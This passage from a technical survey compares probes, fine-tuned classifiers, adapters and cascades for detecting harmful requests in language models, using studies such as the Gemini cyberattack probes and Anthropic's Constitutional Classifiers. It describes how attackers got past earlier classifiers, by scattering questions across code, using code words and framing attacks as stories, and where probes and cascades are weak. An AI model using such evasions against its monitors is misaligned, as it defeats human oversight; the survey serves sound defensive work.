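- The last-token method uses only the final score, on the assumption that the model has gathered the relevant information there by the end.
- A moving average goes through the text and at each token takes half of the new score plus half of the previous average. The verdict depends on the highest value it reaches.
- Attention weighting trains a second set of weights that gives each token an importance aⱼ. The combined score is Σ exp(aⱼ)sⱼ / Σ exp(aⱼ), so important tokens count for more.
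- The window method averages the scores in every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average.
- The last method uses several sets of weights, called heads, takes the highest token score from each head, and adds these up.

Suppose a user hides a harmful passage of 20 tokens in an input of 10,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code. The harmful tokens score 6, all others score −2, and the alarm goes off when the mean score is above 0. The mean is (20 × 6 − 9,980 × 2)/10,000 ≈ −1.98, while a harmless input would get −2.00. Lowering the threshold to −1.99 wouldn't work in practice, because the means of harmless texts vary by far more than 0.02.

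The table compares this input with a 40-token request that contains the same passage. The results for attention weighting assume an importance of 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. The final token is harmless in both inputs.

| Method | 40 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −1.98 |
| Last token | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention weighting | 5.9 | −0.17 |
| Moving average, highest value | 6.0 | 6.0 |
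| Highest ten-token window | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Attention weighting fails on the long input. Each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, but there are 499 times as many harmless tokens, so their combined weight is greater. The same probe works almost perfectly on the short request, so tests on short texts would not reveal the problem.

Taking a maximum has the opposite weakness. If one harmless token in 10,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a 40-token text triggers a false alarm 0.4% of the time and a 10,000-token text 63% of the time. Averaging over a ten-token window first reduces this risk, since a single odd token then has only a tenth of the weight.

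No method is best for every concept. EleutherAI compared the mean and the last token on two collections of datasets, and each did better on one. Attention weighting with eight heads mostly beat the mean, but on the second collection it was not clearly better than the last token. McKenzie and colleagues got their worst results from the last token. They suggest that judging the stakes of a conversation often requires all of it.

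### The Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues faced the problem of long inputs when they built probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, a programmer who wants a security review of their code may sound much like someone looking for a vulnerability to exploit.

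The training set had 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. In the long tests, harmful requests came before, after or between large collections of computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The last column of the table combines the error rates on nine test sets and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Weighted error |
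|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

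The first three probes fail in the ways that the worked example predicts. The mean and ordinary attention weighting lose the attack among the harmless tokens, and the moving average finds it but raises too many false alarms. (The two linear probes may look worse than necessary, given the trouble that the team had with training linear probes on public tasks.)

The team's preferred design combines attention weighting with windows. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, so it isn't strictly linear. It then applies ten attention heads to windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. This probe was trained without any long inputs, yet it missed only 3% of the long attacks.

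Another design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. After about 2,500 attempts, it produced a probe that also relies on maximum scores. The probe's weighted error was 2.5%, not significantly different from the windowed probe's.

Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs worked about as well as using the new probe designs, but cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. At 16 kilobytes per token, the activations for a million-token input take up 16 gigabytes, so they no longer fit in the processors' memory and the software has to keep moving them in and out. A company would have to pay this cost again for every new concept, whereas it chooses a probe design only once, provided the design also works for its other concepts. On public datasets whose test texts resembled the training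 texts, the ordinary attention probe was as good as any of the new designs, so a company that only handles short messages doesn't need them.

The best probes had a weighted error close to that of prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and lower than that of the smaller Flash-Lite. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash and Pro. The gap with Flash was larger on some kinds of attack. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini rewrite attacks as stories, a common way to get around safeguards, and the windowed probe missed 42% of them while Flash missed 21%. In conversations that turned malicious over several messages, the probe missed 26% and Flash 14%.

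The team then combined the probe and Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears inputs that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and the rest go to Flash. This gave a lower error than either detector alone. Kramár and colleagues report that 8% of inputs go to Flash in their main results, but about 3% in an appendix on the same cascade. Even at 8%, the cascade would save more than nine-tenths of the cost of running Flash on every input. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because most of the error ranges overlap. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

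### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect a broader concept, conversations in which a mistake could cause significant harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained their probes entirely on synthetic texts and tested them on other kinds of material. A company that wants a detector before it has any real cases is in the same situation.

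The team first asked GPT-4o for pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low stakes, in the same field and with the same kinds of people. GPT-4o then turned each situation into messages that varied in tone, length, style and language. An earlier attempt that skipped the situations had produced texts whose stakes could be identified from particular words. The team also removed examples that a simple word-count classifier could recognise from words like "minor" or "trivial". About 8,000 texts remained, and generating them took around three hours.

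The probes used activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The test texts came from six outside datasets, including medical records, posts about mental health, and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, so the probes may partly have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

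The attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916, roughly level with prompted or fine-tuned language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters and better than those with one billion. Larger prompted models did better. McKenzie and colleagues give two different figures for prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 0.929 and 0.970, both above the probe's. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Neither could serve as the only monitor, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe as a first filter with a much looser threshold.

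Individual words could still cause the probe to misclassify requests. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also fail to flag requests that advocated "responsible money laundering".

The team continued training the probes on real labelled examples from the test sources, and as few as 32 improved the results considerably. With enough of these examples, the probe outperformed prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Training on synthetic data first still helped when 256 real examples were available. For tax scams, this suggests generating a varied synthetic set first and then adding the first few dozen confirmed cases from live traffic.

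McKenzie and colleagues estimate that an attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, while a monitor with eight billion parameters needs 16 billion, a million times as many. The comparison leaves out training and the computation that produces the activations.

If the company had to run Llama-3.3-70B just to feed the probe, it would need to run the first 31 layers, which takes about 54 billion operations per token, more than three times as many as the eight-billion-parameter monitor. Training a probe also didn't take dramatically less computation. It took up to two hours on one graphics processor, compared with two to three hours on a newer one for the larger fine-tuned monitors. A plain logistic regression on averaged activations would be much faster to train, since it handles one vector per text.

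### Asking the model a question first

A probe can only use information that the model has computed, and a model that is helping with an essay may not compute whether the text contains harassment. In prompted probing, the company adds a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and trains the probe on the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The question causes the model to gather the relevant information at that token.

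Tillman and Mossing tested this on harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Prompted probes were usually the most accurate when labelled examples were scarce. With plenty of examples, ordinary probes came closer to matching them, and any kind of probe could be more accurate than the model's own yes-or-no answer. This advantage was especially large for factual errors. Putting labelled examples into the prompt did not improve the model's answer, so the labels were more useful for training a probe.

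The position of the question determines how the cost grows. If the question comes before the text, it affects the activations of every later token, and the model has to read the text again for each concept. If it comes only at the end, the model can read the text once and then process each question separately. For a text of T tokens, N concepts and q tokens per question, the extra work is roughly

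- question before and after the text: N × (T + q) tokens
- question only after the text: T + N × q tokens

With 2,000 tokens of text, 100 concepts and 40 tokens per question, the first arrangement requires 204,000 extra tokens and the second requires 6,000. Tillman and Mossing found that the second arrangement was nearly as accurate as the first.

The shared reading takes 2,000 tokens because the conversation is copied into a new prompt as plain text. A company might avoid this by adding the question to the original conversation, although McKenzie and colleagues note that the effect on accuracy is unclear. Each concept would still need its own 40 tokens. Processing those 40 tokens in a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B takes about 170,000 times as many operations as running an ordinary attention probe over the entire text.

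More recent results suggest that many concepts could share a question. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested probes for malicious requests on benchmarks not used in training. Adding a classification question helped the probes rank harmful requests above harmless ones, even when the question didn't name the real criterion. Naming it helped mainly at low false positive rates. A company could therefore try one generic question for all its concepts and use specific questions only for those with too many false alarms. The experiments covered only single chat messages and one kind of concept, so the company would have to test this approach on its own concepts.

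### Spending more only on hard inputs

Some probes do extra computation only when their initial prediction is uncertain. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms that multiply entries of the activation together, first in pairs, then in groups of three, and so on up to five. They train the terms one after another and keep the earlier ones fixed, so the probe gives a usable answer at every stage. The probe stops if its predicted probability is close enough to 0 or 1, and otherwise computes the next term.

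In Gemma 3 27B, where an activation has 5,376 entries, the linear part of the probe takes 5,376 multiplications for a text and each further term takes about 344,000. The full probe takes about 257 times as many multiplications as the linear part alone. If 5% of texts needed every term and the rest needed only the linear part, the average would fall to about 14 times as many. Even the full probe takes a tiny amount of computation compared with the model's own forward pass.

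The gain in accuracy was small as well. Oldfield and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts and measured the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On Gemma 3 27B, F1 rose from 88.0 for the linear probe to 88.9 for the full one. Across four models, the gain ranged from 0.04 to 1.4 points. They did not test small training sets, which they expect would need stronger regularisation. For a company with a few hundred examples of a new concept, collecting more examples is probably more worthwhile than switching to the full probe.

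### How close a probe comes to a fine-tuned classifier

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) compares several detectors on sentences from company reports and news articles. Three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences for each of three subjects: the environment, social matters and corporate governance (together known to investors as ESG).

| Detector | Environment | Social | Governance |
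|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear probe | 95.1% | 92.2% | 86.4% |
| Best fine-tuned classifier | 95.7% | 93.4% | 89.7% |

The probes used activations from four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. On the same test sentences, the probes were more accurate than the models' own yes-or-no answers in all 12 combinations of model and subject, by 6.1 percentage points on average. In eight of those combinations, 100 labels were enough for the probe to match the accuracy of the model's answers.

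The probes also beat a set of concept vectors in all 12 combinations, by 4.3 points on average. Hazenoot and colleagues found these vectors by training a non-linear predictor on the labels and extracting the directions in which its output changed most, not by taking differences in means, so the result doesn't contradict *AxBench*. It does show that a more complex way of finding a direction can do worse than a linear classifier such as logistic regression. The probes took a median of 43 minutes to fit, compared with 12 for the vectors, because the researchers trained one for every layer and repeated the process to test it.

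Governance was an easy part of the task, since a classifier that used only the words and two-word phrases in each sentence scored within one point of the best probe. The researchers put each sentence inside a prompt about the subject, so each of the three subjects needed its own set of activations.

The fine-tuned classifiers are versions of RoBERTa, which has a small fraction of the parameters of the models that supplied the activations. On documents that a large model isn't already processing, the classifiers would be more accurate than the probes and take less compute to run.

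## Fine-tuning a detector for each concept

The RoBERTa classifiers that beat the probes on company reports are one kind of fine-tuned detector. A company can fine-tune a separate model that reads the text, attach a small set of trainable weights to the model it monitors, or retrain a copy of that model's last layer. These options reuse different amounts of the monitored model's computation, so they differ in what has to run again for every input.

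### A separate classifier

To turn a language model into a classifier, McKenzie and colleagues replaced its final layer, which converts activations into probabilities for the next token, with a single weighted sum. They then trained all the weights on labelled texts. The company has to store the entire fine-tuned model, which takes 16 gigabytes for eight billion parameters at two bytes each. Each further concept needs another such model and another forward pass over every conversation. Larger classifiers can also need more labels. McKenzie and colleagues' probes used small training sets about as well as a fine-tuned model with one billion parameters, and better than one with eight billion.

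The company can reduce storage and training costs with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. For each concept, the company trains and stores only B and A, which together are called an adapter.

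*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with training all the weights in 400-million-parameter classifiers that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe. Full training was 2–3 percentage points more accurate at learning rates chosen in advance, but the gap closed on the one architecture where the researchers tuned both learning rates by the same search. LoRA also gained 4 points when the model learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, whereas a meaningless sentence of the same length didn't help. Because the verdict comes first, a company can stop the model there in live use, so the only added expense is obtaining the reasons for training.

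### An adapter on the monitored model

The company can also attach an adapter to the model it is monitoring, so that it stores one large model plus a small file for each concept. However, a detector that uses an ordinary adapter can't reuse the forward pass that the model already makes.

The reason is how a language model stores information about earlier text. In each layer, the model computes a key and a value for every token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to determine how much weight each earlier value gets. These keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

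An adapter changes the weights that produce the keys and values. Suppose a token's activation is (1, 2) and the weights for one entry of its key are (3, 1). The cache holds 3 + 2 = 5. If the adapter adds (0.5, −1) to the weights, they become (3.5, 0) and the entry should be 3.5, so the cached number is wrong. The new keys and values also change the layer's output, which changes the activations in all later layers, even those without an adapter. The whole text therefore has to go through the model again, as *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) points out. With a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes far more compute than running a small separate classifier.

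The company could avoid the second pass by leaving the adapter on while the model writes its replies. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) to detect invented names, dates and citations. They trained a linear probe near the end of the model together with adapters in all the layers before it. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, AUROC rose from 0.87 for a linear probe alone to 0.90 with adapters. At a 10% false positive rate, the share of invented items caught rose from 65% to 72%. The researchers consider even the detector with adapters too unreliable for production.

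Leaving the adapter on changes the model's replies. To limit this, the researchers added a penalty for any difference between the next-token probabilities with and without the adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, a medium penalty kept AUROC at 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the linear probe, and a judge model rated the adapted model's answers better than the original's about half the time. So the side effects can be small, but the company has to check for them with every new concept, which it doesn't have to do with a probe. If two such adapters were on at once, each would also change the activations that the other's probe reads, so the company would probably have to train them together.

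### Adapters that switch on after the text

An adapter can reuse the cache if it doesn't change how the model processes the conversation. With Greenewald and colleagues' activated LoRA, the company appends a short trigger sequence to the conversation, and the adapter applies only from that sequence onwards. The model processes the earlier tokens with its original weights, so their keys and values are exactly those already in the cache. The adapted model processes the trigger, attends to the cached keys and values, and generates its verdict.

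If a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the trigger and verdict take another 20, an ordinary adapter processes all 2,020 tokens and an activated one only the last 20. The model still attends to the 2,000 cached tokens as it processes each of the 20, but this takes much less computation than processing them again. Several activated adapters can use the same cache, although each needs its own trigger and verdict. This setup resembles prompted probing with the question placed after the text, except that training also changes how the model processes the question.

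Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, built this into vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, 84% of the tokens that activated adapters needed were already in the cache, compared with none for ordinary adapters. The verdict came up to 58 times faster, with the largest gain for the longest prompts (about 65,000 tokens). Much of the gain disappeared when enough long requests arrived at once to overfill the cache, forcing the server to overwrite stored text.

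Activated adapters may be slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Greenewald and colleagues trained both kinds to detect prompts that try to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. The ordinary adapter caught 89.8% of them and the activated one 86.3%, with false positive rates of 1.1% and 1.3%. Across seven other tasks, each tested with four models, the median difference was zero, but individual results varied widely. The activated adapter did better at classifying Bengali hate speech on all four models, but it scored 35% on a task about altered Hindi sentences with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 86% for the ordinary adapter.

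An activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank than an ordinary adapter to perform as well. Greenewald and colleagues suggest this is because an ordinary adapter can change the text's keys and values so that the relevant information is easy to find. An activated adapter has to use the keys and values that the unmodified model stored.

*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) serves many ordinary adapters from one machine with a single copy of the base model. It does the large multiplication by W for all requests together, then adds each adapter's small contribution separately. With Llama-7B on one GPU, it handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. A server that kept a full copy of the model for each adapter ran out of memory at 100 adapters.

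This makes it practical to keep 2,000 adapters available when each request uses only one, for example when each customer has their own. But a company that wants to check one conversation for ten concepts has to send ten requests, each of which processes the whole conversation. Sheng and colleagues' method saves memory and makes better use of the processor, but it doesn't reduce this repeated processing.

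### Retraining only the last layer

A branch reuses more of the forward pass. The company copies the last layer or layers of the monitored model and retrains the copy to classify text, while the original layers continue to produce replies. The copied layers are the only additional layers it has to store, and the earlier layers process the text once for both replies and classification.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested this design by comparing branches against probes and separate classifiers. They decided against training the main model to classify because this could harm its other abilities, make problems harder to patch, and complicate its training.

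The detectors had to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote about 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful. The researchers then altered the prompts, for example by translating them, enciphering them or putting them into templates that attackers use to get around safeguards. The test set included about 4,000 dangerous questions altered in such ways, some of which weren't used in the training set, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get harmful answers from a model. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so false positive rates should be lower on ordinary traffic.

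The separate classifiers came in five sizes, the largest as big as the monitored model. The researchers also trained three linear probes: a mean probe, a moving-average probe, and a suffix probe. For the suffix probe, they appended a question about biological harm to the prompt, and the probe read the question's last token. The branch received the same question and learned to complete the answer with "harmful" or "not".

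To compare the detectors, the researchers modified AUROC so that it covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and uses a logarithmic scale. The range from 0.1% to 1% then counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. For example, detector A might catch 20% of harmful prompts in the lower range and 90% in the upper one, while detector B catches 70% in both. A would average 84% on an ordinary scale, where the upper range is ten times as wide, but 55% on the logarithmic scale. B would average 70% on either scale, and is the better choice for a company that can tolerate few false alarms.

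The table gives each detector's extra computation as a share of the monitored model's. The figures for the mean probe, the moving-average probe and the branch are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

| Detector | Extra computation | Result on the log-scaled measure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6% | Better than the mean probe |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% | Slightly below the two better probes |
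| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | Above all the probes |
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | About level with the branch |
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Worst of all |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between small and medium |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between small and medium |
| Branch with one retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with large |

The branch matched a classifier that needed about six times as much computation. Most of the branch's computation seems to come from the appended question, because the suffix probe already takes 3% without any retrained layer. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

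On texts like those in the training set, the branches' loss was as high as that of small classifiers that did far worse on the test prompts. A company that compared detectors only on examples held back from its training data might therefore reject the branch by mistake. The researchers think a branch generalises better because it builds on a larger model.

The researchers also tried cascades whose second stage was a classifier as large as the monitored model. The average computation per prompt is the first detector's computation plus the second's multiplied by the share of prompts passed on to it. If the moving-average probe passes on 5% of harmless prompts, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the monitored model's computation. With the branch as the first detector, it is 9.25%. Both cascades used less than a tenth of the computation of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss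 of performance. The probe was the best choice when monitoring was limited to less than 5% of the monitored model's computation. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, probably because the first detector cleared harmless prompts that the large one would have flagged.

No detector faced attackers trying to defeat it. The human attackers in the test data had targeted other models and knew nothing about these detectors. A probe or branch might be easier to fool than a separate classifier because it is part of the model under attack. A cascade adds another weakness, because an attack that fools the lightweight first detector never reaches the stronger one. The comparison may also slightly favor the branches and probes, since longer training could have improved the small separate classifiers.

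### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested a similar cascade against such attacks in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.). The earlier system used one classifier for prompts and another for replies, and attackers had found two ways around it. They scattered a harmful question across pieces of computer code so that the prompt looked harmless, or they had the model use code words such as "food flavorings" for chemicals so that the reply looked harmless. The researchers therefore replaced both classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt, checking the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it.

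This was safer but cost 50% more, so they added a smaller fine-tuned classifier to screen the traffic first. In the final version, a linear probe on the monitored model's activations screens the traffic instead. When the probe passes an exchange on, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads it. The final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and Haiku's (45%).

| System | Relative cost | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
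|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Most of the last saving comes from the probe needing almost no computation. The small classifier takes a third as much computation as the large one and runs on all traffic, while the large one runs on about 10% of it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything. With the probe in place of the small classifier, only 5.5% of traffic goes to the large one, so the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43.

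In more than 1,700 hours of attacks aimed at the final system, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. This largely resolves the doubt about adaptive attacks, at least for a probe used with a fine-tuned classifier. Attackers found only one to five serious weaknesses in each of the last three systems, so the differences in safety between them could be due to chance.

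Adding the probe's score to Haiku's gave a more robust detector than either one alone or a pair of fine-tuned classifiers. The probe's and Haiku's mistakes overlapped less than the two classifiers' did. On its own, the probe was nearly as good as Haiku at stopping recorded attacks but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

To add a new subject, the company would still need a written policy, synthetic conversations, another round of fine-tuning for Haiku and a new probe, despite the low running cost. The probe was the easy part, since about a quarter of the training data was enough for it.

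### Directions from steering adapters

A company that has already fine-tuned a model to behave in a certain way might hope to use the same adapter to detect that behaviour. A rank-one adapter seems especially suitable because it changes a layer's output along a single direction b, which looks like a concept direction. For a layer input x, the adapter computes the weighted sum a·x, where a is a vector of weights, and adds (a·x)b to the layer's output.

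In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models and 11 tasks, such as writing code in C++. They trained rank-one LoRA adapters on ten examples of the desired output per task, and did the same with ReFT, a related method that modifies activations instead of weights. Then they projected the last token's activation for new prompts onto each learned direction and fitted a simple classifier to the score. For comparison, they used random directions and directions from probes trained on up to 200 labelled prompts. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models, where guessing would give 50%.

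| Source of the direction | Average over all layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 93–97% | 98–99% |
| LoRA | 70–74% | 90–97% |
| ReFT | 68–74% | 89–96% |
| Random | 66–68% | 85–96% |

The LoRA and ReFT directions were only slightly better than random ones at detecting concepts, even though the adapters usually changed the model's behaviour as intended. A direction that makes a model write C++ evidently need not separate requests for C++ from other requests. A company that wants a detector should therefore train one, even if it already has a steering adapter for the concept.

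We can infer little about fine-tuned classifiers from this result. These adapters weren't trained for detection, and they were trained on only ten examples, while the probes had up to 200 labels. The test also used b, the direction the adapter writes to, rather than a, the weights it applies to its input. A fine-tuned classifier classifies text after the whole modified network has processed it, so its accuracy doesn't depend on any one direction in the original activations. When Obeso and colleagues trained adapters for detection, the adapters beat the linear probe.

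### When fine-tuning is worth the cost

Fine-tuning helps most when the evidence for a concept is subtle or spread over several parts of a text. Invented citations can look just like real ones, and adapters improved detection of them on every model Obeso and colleagues tried. Guan and colleagues' fine-tuned classifiers also raised far fewer false alarms than their best probe at the same nominal threshold.

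Some concepts also have no direction in the activations. Suppose a company wants to catch replies in the wrong language, and one entry of the activation is 1 if the question is in French while another is 1 if the reply is. The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) are errors, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are fine. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, the two errors have scores that add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two correct replies. The errors therefore can't both score higher than both correct replies, whatever the weights. A fine-tuned layer can compute a new entry for "the languages differ", after which a weighted sum works. (A large model may well compute such an entry by itself, so the company should try a probe first.)

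A small neural network trained on frozen activations can also solve this problem, with far fewer resources than fine-tuning. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such a network detects invented content better than a linear probe. Fine-tuning is necessary only if the information is missing from the activations or spread too widely across them for a small network to combine.

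Many companies can't use linear probes, because they use a model through an online service that returns text but no activations. They can still use a classifier that reads text, which works with any model. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes one that the Singapore government uses to screen text for various services. In one example, it flags unsafe content in local slang that OpenAI's moderation service misses.

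Despite these advantages, a fine-tuned classifier may learn its training set too narrowly. The small classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained were more accurate than a prompted eight-billion-parameter model on prompts like those in training. On harmless prompts that looked harmful, they raised false alarms 27–66% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the prompted model. They also did 8–23 percentage points worse on adversarial prompts. One possible cause of the false alarms is that 59% of the training prompts were unsafe, partly because the published dataset contained thousands of them twice.

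A probe trained on suitable data can also outperform a ready-made classifier. Oldfield and colleagues' probes outperformed several much larger prompted models and safety classifiers on a public set of harmful prompts. The probes had trained on prompts from the same collection and the other models had not been tuned to it, so the comparison shows the value of suitable training data more than the strength of either method.

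### One classifier with many labels

A company can avoid running a separate fine-tuned model for each concept by training one classifier to return several labels. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a classifier for Indian languages whose prompt lists 23 categories of harm, followed by the conversation. The classifier labels the user's message and the reply as safe or unsafe and lists any categories they violate, so one adapter covers all 23 concepts in a single reading of the text.

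Adding a 24th label to the classifier is harder than adding a probe. Suppose the new label is for tax scams. Some of the existing training conversations may contain tax scams labelled "safe" or "fraud", so the company has to look through them again. Otherwise they would teach the classifier to miss tax scams. The company then has to retrain weights that all the labels depend on. The classifier may get worse at recognising threats, or flag them more readily, even though nothing about that category has changed. The company therefore has to test all 24 labels again, whereas adding a probe doesn't change the scores of existing probes. Greenewald and colleagues make the same objection to adapters that cover several tasks, and add that they are harder to train than adapters for one task.

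Meta's Llama Guard detects a fixed list of risks in prompts and replies. *AEGIS* (2024) replaced that list with its own by training an adapter on 11,000 examples in three passes, using a machine with eight graphics processors. Meta has also released new models as its requirements changed. According to *ReasoningShield* (2025), the third Llama Guard adopted a different list of hazards and supported eight languages, and the fourth can also process images.

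The company can train its existing classifier further instead of starting over for each concept. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that adapting a classifier to a new policy this way took less data and gave better results than training a new one for that policy alone. Because the list of categories is part of the prompt, the company can also try adding a line for tax scams without any training. When Llama Guard was prompted with the different categories of an OpenAI dataset, it did about as well on that dataset as OpenAI's own moderation service, and better with a few examples in the prompt. But the new line could affect verdicts on the old categories, so the company would still have to run the tests even though it avoids retraining. It can spread the work of retraining and testing over several concepts by retraining only a few times a year, using a probe or a prompted classifier for each new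 concern until then.

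## How computing costs grow from one concept to a thousand

One classifier with 24 labels reads a conversation once, while 24 separate classifiers read it 24 times. A company can compare such options before it builds anything by writing the total cost as

C = F + K(E + B) + T(s + Kr)

- F is the fixed set-up cost, mostly for software that captures activations or runs a second model.
- K is the number of concepts.
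- E is the cost of writing, collecting and checking examples for one concept.
- B is the cost of fitting one detector to those examples.
- T is the number of tokens that the monitored model reads and writes while the detectors are in use.
- s is the running cost per token that all the detectors share.
- r is the running cost per token that each concept adds.

Each new concept adds E + B + Tr to the total cost, because F and s don't change with K.

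A computed direction or a linear probe has a tiny r, so most of its marginal cost is E. F can be large, but the company pays it once. A separate fine-tuned classifier has a large r and usually a larger B. A prompted classifier has almost no E or B, but its r is the largest if it reads the conversation again for each concept.

Using a classifier with many labels changes the running computation from r to s, but the fitting computation can grow faster than in the formula. If the company retrains on all the examples each time it adds a label, the first round covers one label's examples, the second covers two, and so on. Adding 100 labels one at a time then takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 times the fitting computation for one label, while adding them all at once takes 100 times.

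### One model and up to a thousand concepts

Suppose the monitored model has 70 billion active parameters, 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers, like Llama-3.3-70B. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token, which in some designs are only a fraction of the total. Each requires a multiplication and an addition, so the forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token.

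A linear probe does one multiplication and one addition for each of the activation's 8,192 entries, or 16,384 operations per token. This adds 8,192 / 70 billion, or about 0.000012%, to the model's computation. A separate classifier with eight billion parameters adds 8/70, or 11.4%. A branch that copies the last layer adds 1/80, or 1.25%.

Some detectors also need a question after the text. The table assumes 2,000-token conversations and a different 40-token question for each concept. Each question adds 2% to the computation because it has to go through the whole model.

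| Extra computation for K concepts | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.000012% | 0.00012% | 0.0012% | 0.012% |
| Last-layer branches without questions | 1.25% | 12.5% | 125% | 1,250% |
| Questions to the monitored model after the stored conversation | 2% | 20% | 200% | 2,000% |
| Last-layer branches with questions | 3.25% | 32.5% | 325% | 3,250% |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter classifiers | 11.4% | 114% | 1,140% | 11,400% |
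| One 8-billion-parameter classifier with K labels | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Prompted 70-billion-parameter model, one reading per concept | 100% | 1,000% | 10,000% | 100,000% |

The figure for a branch with a question is close to the illustrative 4.25% that Cunningham and colleagues used for the same design. The ratio between probes and classifiers also fits published estimates. Guan and colleagues compared a four-billion-parameter classifier with a probe on activations of 5,120 numbers. Dividing 4 billion by 5,120 gives about 780,000, near their figure of 760,000.

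For one concept, a branch takes far less computation than a separate classifier, but ten branches take more than a single classifier with many labels, as do four branches with questions. Linear probes would reach the same 11.4% only at almost a million concepts.

The classifier's row stays flat because a thousand labels need only a thousand weighted sums at the end, which use about four million weights in total. If the classifier instead reads a list of categories in its prompt, a thousand descriptions of 30 tokens each add 30,000 tokens. The company can put the list first and store its keys and values for reuse, but each token of the conversation still requires extra computation to attend to them.

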